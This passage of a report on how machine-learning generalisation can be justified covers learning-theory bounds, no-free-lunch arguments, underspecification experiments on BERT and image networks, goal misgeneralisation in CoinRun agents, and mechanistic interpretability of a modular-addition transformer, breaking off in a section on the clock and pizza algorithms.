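For a class H of 2²⁰ rules, a permitted error of 5 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent (δ = 0.01), ln |H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Dividing their sum by the permitted error, 0.05, gives 369.4. With 370 training examples, there is therefore at least a 99 per cent chance that every rule in H that fits them all has a true error of 5 per cent or less, whichever of these rules the procedure returns.

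If someone has already chosen one rule and tests it on fresh cases, there is only one candidate, so ln |H| is zero and the requirement becomes ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 92.1. A rule whose true error is above 5 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 93 fresh cases.

The claim about the procedure takes 370 examples, 277 more than the 93 tests needed for the claim about one result, because the procedure searches through a million rules. A developer who tries 1,000 finished networks on the same test cases and keeps one that makes no mistakes falls in between, and needs (ln 1,000 + ln 100)/0.05, or 231 cases, for the same protection.

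Both figures depend on the distribution staying the same. If the hospital's fresh x-rays come from the two public collections it trained on, the test cases come from the wrong distribution and neither figure applies to its wards. The statistician Glenn Shafer makes this point in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium on a book about learning theory by Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni. He notes that the standard datasets of machine learning usually fail statistical tests of this assumption, so researchers routinely shuffle them before applying methods that rely on it.

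Shafer also recalls a 1703 exchange in which Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz that if the younger of two people had outlived the older in 1,000 pairs and not in 500, one could safely conclude that this outcome was twice as probable as the reverse. Leibniz answered that new diseases appear, and that no number of observed deaths limits what may happen later. Harman and Kulkarni reply to Shafer that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly, as in reading handwritten postcodes. That seems a fair reply for postcodes, but it would have been less reassuring for chest x-rays in early 2020, when Covid-19 was a new disease.

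### After the rule has been chosen

The 99 per cent guarantee in the first calculation describes what to expect before anyone draws the sample. As Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, it is not the probability that the selected rule is good. Once the procedure has returned a rule, strictly speaking, we can conclude from the guarantee only that a reliable method selected it.

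The same caution applies to the 93 tests. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 networks from a supplier, of which one is perfect and the rest have a true error of 6 per cent. It tests each on 93 fresh cases and keeps those that make no mistakes. A faulty network passes with probability 0.94⁹³, or about 0.3 per cent, well within the 1 per cent that the guarantee allows. But about three of the 999 faulty networks will pass, so roughly three-quarters of the networks the hospital keeps are faulty. If most of the supplier's networks were perfect, almost all of those kept would be perfect too. How confident the hospital should be in a network that passes therefore depends partly on how often the supplier's procedure produces good ones.

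A longer test can overcome a bad history. With 200 cases instead of 93, a faulty network would pass about four times in a million. Sterkenburg remarks that practitioners justify a trained model mainly by its performance on separate test data, and much less by the formal properties of the algorithm that produced it. In deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, they choose an architecture largely by trial and error, and its inductive biases are poorly understood. He insists that they can still learn from theory that training succeeds only if those biases suit the problem.

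### Classes without a perfect rule

Most hypothesis classes are infinite and contain no perfect rule, so the theory can't rely on counting their members. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, instead. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

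For the three-switch lamp, the class of all 256 rules shatters the full set of eight settings, so its VC dimension is 8. The class of rules of the form "the lamp is on if at least *k* switches are up", with *k* from 0 to 4, has VC dimension 1. It can label any single setting either way, but it cannot shatter a pair, because no rule turns the lamp on for one setting and off for another with at least as many switches up.

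For yes-or-no classification, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The sample size needed is then proportional, up to constants, to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

A richer class of rules needs more data, and halving the permitted margin ε requires four times as much. This formula has ε² where the earlier one had ε, because when even the best rule makes mistakes, a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. As Shafer complains, the sample sizes in such results tend to be enormous, because the results have to hold for even the worst possible distribution.

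A class of rules with only one adjustable number can have infinite VC dimension. The curves y = sin(*ax*) are an example when used as boundaries between two labels, because they oscillate more and more quickly as *a* grows. A class with low VC dimension can also contain complicated rules. The first calculation would have given 370 for any 2²⁰ rules, even if all of them were strange and grue-like, provided that one was correct. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory supports a preference for simple classes, meaning classes that can fit few patterns, but not for simple rules as such.

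A small class also carries a risk, because the guarantee covers only how the selected rule compares with the others on the list. Suppose that all eight settings are equally likely, that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and that the procedure considers only the "at least *k*" rules. With enough data it will almost certainly select "never on", the best of the five. The guarantee then holds even though the selected rule is wrong for three of the eight settings, an error of 37.5 per cent.

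### No free lunch

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to threaten any attempt to justify learned generalisation. The lamp example is large enough to derive a simple version. After the five observations, eight rules still fit, and a learning algorithm must give an answer for each of the three untried settings. Whatever it answers, its scores against the eight rules are as follows.

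| Untried settings right | Possible truths that give this score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 1)/8 = 12/8, or 1.5 out of 3, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. The calculation doesn't depend on how the algorithm works or on which labels the five observations had, so it applies equally to an algorithm that takes the shortest rule and to one that reverses every answer the first would give. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the candidate that does best on data kept out of training is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

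Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion, because averaging over the eight truths with equal weights brings back the even-handed starting point from which no algorithm can learn anything about new cases. Wolpert replied to this kind of objection that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must defend the distribution over possible worlds, since he introduced it.

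A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard methods take more than data as input. Empirical risk minimisation also takes a hypothesis class, which expresses the user's assumptions about the problem, and the method can be justified relative to that class. For any learnable class, the rule with the lowest training error will, with enough data, probably perform nearly as well as the best rule in the class, whereas choosing the rule with the highest training error has no such guarantee.

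This has the same form as Goldman's requirement that reasoning be conditionally reliable, with the hypothesis class among the premises. It also leaves the premises unsupported. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that each assumption needs a justification, which will usually rest on further assumptions. They see an advantage in having to justify particular claims, such as that a lamp's state depends only on how many switches are up, instead of a general claim that nature is orderly, which nobody knows how to state precisely, let alone defend.

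Their account, which justifies a learning method relative to its assumptions, fits statistics better than deep learning. A statistician who chooses a small class of rules can often say why. The developer of a large network also supplies a class, since the architecture determines which rules the weights can express, but her choice seldom reflects a specific belief about x-rays. A justification relative to unstated assumptions gives her little to rely on.

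### Harman and Kulkarni on the problem of induction

Harman and Kulkarni offer statistical learning theory as one answer to the old question of what anyone can prove about induction without relying on it. Some philosophers had held that people justify their methods of inference by adjusting methods and beliefs to each other until they agree. Harman and Kulkarni reply that, according to psychological evidence, the results are fragile and unreliable. They propose assessing a method by how likely its conclusions are to be correct. The theorem about VC dimension does this for empirical risk minimisation, assuming that there is a single distribution but nothing about what it is.

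In the same symposium, the philosopher Michael Strevens objects that this justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce. He describes a traveller about to board an aircraft. Strevens says a traditional philosopher of science can tell her there is good reason to think the theory behind the wings' design is true, while a learning theorist can only tell her that the theory came from a method that will eventually reach the truth.

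He adds that even the rule such a method aims to find usually isn't true. If 70 per cent of patients with a certain x-ray have pneumonia, the best yes-or-no rule classifies every such x-ray as pneumonia. The user knows that the rule is wrong about 30 per cent of these patients, so she can consider it useful but not a true description of the disease.

Harman and Kulkarni answer that they never meant the theory to cover all of science. They also say that the training data and the features of a new case together support whatever classification the method recommends for that case. This partly answers the objection, since it gives someone using the method in a hospital a reason to believe a particular diagnosis. But the reason is only as good as the method. If the method has selected a rule that relies on the space above the patient's shoulders, their account implies that the data support that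 rule's diagnoses too.

Strevens's complaint also seems stronger against theorems about eventual convergence than against those about finite samples. A developer with 370 examples and the right hypothesis class has a guarantee without waiting for the long run. But that guarantee is about how her method usually performs, and someone relying on the network she trained wants to know about that particular network.

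### Why the classical bounds fail for large networks

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that changed how researchers saw these guarantees. They replaced each label in a standard set of 50,000 training images, which had ten categories such as aeroplanes and frogs, with a random one. Ordinary image networks still learned all the training labels. They did no better than chance on new images, because the random labels had no relation to the images, whereas the same architectures trained on the real labels classified most new images correctly.

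These results severely limit what the classical theory can guarantee for such networks. A bound on true error that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error, and that holds for every distribution, must be practically the same for random labels as for real ones, because all three quantities were practically the same in both cases. The true error with random labels was about 90 per cent, so a valid bound had to allow at least that much error for both networks, although the one trained on real labels did far better. In terms of VC dimension, a class that can fit almost any labelling of the training images is too rich for 50,000 examples to guarantee anything.

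Restricting the class isn't an attractive remedy, because bigger networks often do better. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network able to fit the data. This is consistent with the theorems, which give an amount of data that is enough for success in the worst case. But the explanation for the networks' success has to lie in something the theorems leave out, such as which of the many fitting rules training tends to find.

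### A preference for simple rules

One candidate explanation is that networks are biased towards simple rules before they see any data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard and colleagues, examines this on problems like the lamp's but with seven on-or-off inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, which allow 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3 × 10³⁸. Networks with random weights produce a given rule far more often if it has a short description than if it is complicated.

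Mingard and colleagues use how often networks with random weights compute each rule as its prior probability, and combine this with how well the rule fits the training data. The result closely predicts which rules networks learn by gradient descent. They can also weaken the bias towards simple rules by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. Networks then generalise worse on simple targets, even though they can still express the same rules.

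This is good evidence that the architecture and starting weights supply an inductive bias that cannot be found by counting the rules a network can express. The evidence comes from small problems in which researchers can estimate how often rules occur, and a large network might differ. The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to this bias, which helps when the right rule is simple. The x-ray network suggests a further limit, since "look above the shoulders" is also a simple rule. Experiments are needed to tell whether the optimiser adds its own bias.

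### Bounds that depend on the rule

The derivation of the 370 can be adapted to take such a preference into account. Before seeing the data, give each rule a weight *w*(*h*), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then divide the permitted failure probability δ among the rules in proportion to their weights, instead of equally. By the same steps as before, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule that fits all *m* examples satisfies

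L(*h*) ≤ (ln(1/*w*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

The class can now be infinite. One way to assign the weights is to fix a code for the rules, in which no complete description is the beginning of another, and give a rule that takes *b* bits a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. With 370 examples and 99 per cent confidence, a 20-bit rule that fits them all has an error bound of 5 per cent, as before. The bound is 20 per cent for a 100-bit rule and 189 per cent for a 1,000-bit rule. The last bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

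PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single rules to a random choice among rules. Let P be a probability distribution over rules, fixed before the data arrive, and let Q be any distribution chosen afterwards. In a common version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / 2*m*]

L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the average true error and average training error of a rule drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q is P restricted to the rules that fit the data, the divergence is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the total probability of those rules under P.

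A bound of this form can distinguish real labels from random ones. Let P be the distribution of rules that random weights produce, and suppose for illustration that one random network in 10²⁰⁰⁰ fits all 50,000 real labels. The divergence is then about 4,600, and at 99 per cent confidence the bound on the average true error is about 21 per cent. Random labels can be assigned in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, and each random network matches exactly one, so the share of networks that match a randomly chosen labelling is typically no more than about one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The divergence is then at least about 115,000 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, as it should for labels that cannot be predicted.

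In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that bounds of this kind already explain much of what people find puzzling about large networks. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which keeps a very flexible class of functions but prefers some of them to others. He points out that older flexible models, such as polynomials with a penalty on the higher powers, can also fit pure noise and still generalise well on structured data.

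Sterkenburg still wrote at the end of 2025 that nobody understands theoretically why such rich classes generalise. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a bound can certify that a trained network will do well, based on the network's short description, without explaining why training produced such a network.

These results fall between the two standards. The bound depends on the rule that training produced, so two runs of the same procedure can have different bounds. But its confidence level is a property of the whole method over repeated samples. Like the earlier bounds, this bound assumes that the distribution does not change. It also requires fixing the weights on the rules beforehand. If grue-like rules get the highest weights, the theorem is still valid, but the bound is useless for most real problems.

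### Facts about the domain

The philosopher John Norton's material theory of induction gives a general answer to what makes a preference among rules appropriate. According to the theory, local facts support inductive inferences, and no universal rule of inference does. In an example Sterkenburg adapts from Norton, a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form can conclude that all samples probably have it, because of a principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The chemist could not draw a similar conclusion about size from one sample. Sterkenburg objects that the theory goes too far, because it leaves no role for general learning rules such as empirical risk minimisation.

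In *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?*, Spelda and Stritecky (2024) try to base justification on both outputs and process. They start from underdetermination. When a network can fit anything, minimising training error gives equal support to every generalisation that fits the data, so it justifies none of them over the others. A penalty on complexity can favour one, and they argue that this is legitimate when the penalty links the risk of error to facts about the domain.

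Spelda's main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large network contains a much smaller one that would do about as well if trained alone from the same starting weights. Classical theory may be unable to show that training error tracks true error across all the rules the large network could express. Spelda proposes that the small network can provide a local form of stability instead, so that the justification no longer has to cover all of those rules.

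The proposal is right to look for a connection between simplicity and the subject matter, since a preference for simplicity cannot justify anything without one. It is less clear that a small subnetwork provides that connection. Researchers usually find such a subnetwork by training the large network and removing the weights that matter least, so it reflects whatever regularities the training data contained. In the hospital's case, those include the space above the shoulders, which is a fact about two collections of images and not about Covid-19.

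## Experiments on models with equal test scores

A held-out test can miss faults such as the Covid network's reliance on the space above the shoulders. To find such faults, researchers train several networks to nearly the same test score, then give them inputs for which the rules they might have learned would give different outputs.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs used the same training pairs and started from the same BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the pairs and in the random starting weights of a small added layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

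On MNLI pairs kept out of training, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the pairs. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This works for "The nurse thanked the pilot and the cook" followed by "The nurse thanked the cook", but fails for the five kinds of pair below. HANS treats "contradicts" and "neither" as a single answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

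| Kind of pair | Example of a false implication | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot → The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse behind the pilot thanked the cook → The cook thanked the pilot | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the cook saw → The pilot thanked the cook | 9% | 67% | 33% |
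| Conjunction | The nurse thanked the pilot and the cook → The pilot thanked the cook | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot → The nurse thanked the pilot | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent among models whose MNLI scores were within 1.2 points of each other. Accuracy across all five kinds combined ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Every model scored at least 93 per cent when the shortcut gave the right answer.

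McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the MNLI data about equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on small accidents of training. They propose using models with a stronger inductive bias, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. All 100 models failed on the passive pairs, so a developer could have discovered that failure from one run. On the swapped pairs, however, a developer might have concluded from one run that fine-tuned BERT has some grasp of word order, and from another that it has none.

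Later work indicates that the good and bad models differ in more than degree. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups occupy separate basins, which are low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Research on the inside of networks could test whether such differences can predict failures.

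### Judging the procedure and judging one model

Some of the variation between runs in such experiments is noise, because a test set contains a limited number of examples. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a different task. The smaller model's test score had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the researchers estimated that it would be 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation came from real differences between the trained models.

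Noise of this kind can't account for the HANS results. Even if there had been only 100 swapped pairs, it would have produced a standard deviation of about 4 points, but the actual standard deviation was 17.

Under the output standard, the MNLI score justifies a claim about sentence pairs like those in MNLI, but not about swapped pairs. A supporter of that standard can add HANS to the tests and keep the model that does best. This is a good answer, but only if someone has already thought of the shortcut.

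Judged by the process standard, the fine-tuning procedure is clearly unreliable for such sentences. Across all five kinds of pair, the models had a mean accuracy of 28 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 points, so at most about a quarter of the models can have reached the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

That verdict is hard to apply to any one model. It is the same for the model that got every swapped pair wrong and the one that got two-thirds of them right, because the same procedure produced both. Counting the seed and the data order as part of the process would separate the two models, but each process would then be a single run, and the generality problem would return. A wide spread in results between seeds should lower confidence in an untested model from that procedure, but it doesn't show which models are good.

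Choosing the run with the best ordinary score may not help either. In the 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT, the top 15 per cent on one set of held-out examples were only 0.09 points better than average on another. Somebody has to test each model on the inputs that matter. As with the supplier's networks, a pass is weaker evidence if most runs fail.

### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem is common. They call a training pipeline (roughly what this report calls a learning procedure) underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They also repeated the HANS experiment and found that the results depended on the seed for BERT's original training as well as the fine-tuning seed.

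Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which a model scores better on the data by learning the wrong rule. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Since the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, a network that ignored them would have done worse on the held-out test. The hospital's Covid network has a fault of this kind, and retraining it with another seed would probably produce the same fault. When a pipeline is underspecified, some of the models with the best score may have learned the right rule, but the developer can't identify them from the score.

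Underspecification can occur even in a model with two adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β or D separately.

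For example, a transmission rate β of 1.3 per day with infections lasting D = 1 day gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 20. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is about 3 per cent in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

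Their experiments on large networks included 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier that had already been trained on about 300 million images. They tested both groups on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

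| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do best on distorted images. BiT did better on average, but its copies' scores still varied.

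The average ResNet-50 copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between copies, so a lucky seed would recover little of the loss. Most of this failure comes from the training procedure as a whole, as does BERT's failure on passive sentences. The swapped sentence pairs are a stronger example of underspecification, because the choice of run could change the result on them from complete failure to moderate success.

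Disagreement between copies can still be a useful warning. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary photographs on average, and for 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. Agreement is less informative, because copies trained in the same way can share a fault.

### An agent that runs past the coin

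*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such a shared fault in networks that play simple video games. In reinforcement learning, a network, usually called an agent, takes actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earned the same reward, and the training record supported both rules equally.

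When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, such as getting stuck.

An agent's success rate may not show whether it is seeking the coin or heading for the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because an agent heading for the end often touches the coin on the way. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from being better at staying alive.

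"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since it could mean moving right or to the final wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued to the right in all of them. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the two components had learned different rules from the same rewards.

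In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with both choices, so the preference for colour over shape must have come from the inductive bias of the learning procedure.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. An agent trained with cheese in the top right-hand corner kept using that location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. The CoinRun result therefore doesn't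 show how much variation is enough in general.

Unlike the BERT models, Langosco's agents behaved consistently across seeds. Comparing repeated runs would have made the training procedure look very reliable, even though it consistently produced the unintended rule. Variation between seeds is evidence that the training data fit more than one rule. The data can also fit several rules when seeds agree, because a strong inductive bias can make every run learn the same one.

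Either standard can detect the problem if an evaluator includes test levels with the coin moved. Without those levels, the agent passes its held-out test and the procedure has an excellent record. The process standard does direct attention to how the training levels are arranged, so before running any test, a developer could notice that the coin never moves.

### Random networks that fit the data

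The agents' preference for moving right, like their preference for yellow, could come from the architecture or from the optimiser. Which one it comes from matters for the process standard, because a developer who changes the optimiser needs to know whether the procedure's past successes are still relevant.

Replacing the optimiser is one way to separate the two. An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained one image network with 11 methods that use gradients and two that don't. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the choice of optimiser was not the main reason they generalised well.

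*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) went further by removing optimisation altogether. Its "guess and check" method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, the networks it found did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at each step). This supports the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't.

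Real architectures are biased towards simple rules, so a random search is more likely to succeed with them than with the three-switch lamp, but guess and check is still far too slow for ordinary use. Random guesses with even odds on each label get all 16 two-way labels right about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion. The experiments therefore used tiny training sets with only two categories.

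Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the way Chiang and colleagues set the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens, they obtained 2,000 networks with each method that classified all 16 correctly. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average accuracy on new images was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent.

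The reason is that large starting weights produce large outputs. Once such a network gets the training labels right, its measured error is close to zero, so the gradients become tiny and learning almost stops, even though some training images can still be very close to the boundary between the two categories. Smaller starting weights let training continue and move the boundary further from those images. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change how these networks classify images.

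Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. This is strong evidence that the optimiser contributed something beyond fitting the data, at least in these small problems.

Making the networks wider, with more units in each layer, improved those trained by gradient descent but hardly affected the random ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers made the random networks worse, and those trained by gradient descent got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this harm to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

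Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training error, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and concluded that width also helps random networks. Peleg and Hein object that this adjustment isn't comparable across networks of different widths, and a different adjustment reversed the result. Average accuracy on new images needs no such adjustment, so Peleg and Hein's conclusion about width seems better supported.

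Teney and colleagues note in *Neural Redshift* that gradient descent also works without its random element, which they give as another reason to doubt that the optimiser explains generalisation. But this shows only that the randomness is unnecessary. Peleg and Hein's comparison tests the separate claim that following gradients helps.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contains proofs about matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which a product of matrices takes the place of a network. Here, guess and check generalises worse as width increases and is provably inferior to gradient descent. It generalises better as depth increases, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. The effect of depth may therefore depend on the problem, and neither result shows what happens in a large language model.

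Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, offer the strongest theoretical support for the architecture's role. They consider a network with D layers of W units each, and suppose that a much smaller network, with d layers of w units, could explain the data. They prove that if someone picks at random from all the weight settings within a fixed range that fit *n* examples, the resulting network's error rate will probably be at most about

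*wdWD* / *n*

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and a smaller one with 3 layers of 10 units, *wdWD* is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights.

The proof counts the ways the large network can imitate the small one. A few units in each layer reproduce the small network, and they must receive almost no input from the other units. The weights leading into those other units can then take nearly any value, so a great many settings of the large network compute nearly the same good rule. As examples accumulate, fewer settings with bad rules fit the data by luck, and eventually the good settings greatly outnumber them.

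Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels, which the random network must also fit. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly *W*ε, which is much weaker for wide networks. With *W* = 1,000 units per layer and 1 per cent of labels wrong, the bound is 1,000 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Their result is compatible with Peleg and Hein's experiments. A random network that fits the training data may generalise reasonably well because of its architecture, while gradient descent finds a better one among those that fit the same data. An architecture's success with one optimiser is therefore only partial evidence of how it will perform with another. Like the earlier bounds, the theorem assumes that the distribution doesn't change, so it gives no guarantee when someone moves the coin.

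## Evidence from inside trained networks

An evaluator who knew that the CoinRun agent's rule was "go to the end" would not need to think of testing it with the coin moved. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover such rules by using a network's weights and internal signals to work out what it computes. They study the network's mechanism, not its learning procedure. This approach is appealing because a fully known computation determines the network's output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

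### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a small network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind most language models) to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

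An ordinary clock, with 12 numbers instead of 113, can illustrate how Nanda and colleagues think the network adds. Each hour adds 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network adds 10 and 3 in three steps.

1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. These are 0.5 and −0.87 for the number 10, and 0 and 1 for the number 3.
2. It multiplies and combines these values according to two standard identities:
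   - cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
   - sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*a* + *b* − *c*). The results of step 2 are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, so one o'clock scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87 and seven o'clock scores −1.

If 113 numbers were spread once around a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves little room for error. The network instead uses five circles, on which moving from one number to the next covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

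Nanda and colleagues checked this account by interfering with the network. Removing the signals at the five spacings, or frequencies, reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. They also found that the network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes of training and built the adding mechanism between passes 1,400 and 9,400. A penalty on large weights then removed what it had memorised, and its results on new pairs improved sharply only at that stage. A held-out test at pass 9,000 would therefore have suggested that the network had learned little of general use, even though most of the mechanism was already there.

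This is an advantage of looking inside the network, but it depended on hindsight. The researchers knew which five frequencies to track because they had already analysed the finished network, and they say they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

The account also explains why the network succeeds on new pairs, since the identities hold for every pair of numbers. But it is an approximation, and captures 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Someone who only wanted to know whether the network adds correctly could try all 12,769 pairs. Knowing the mechanism would be more useful in a task with too many inputs to test.

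### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks with perfect accuracy at this kind of addition do not all add in the same way. The researchers used 59 numbers and varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that adjusts how much each input contributes. Attention lets a network multiply signals, which the clock method requires. When the researchers held attention constant, the networks appeared to use a different method, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

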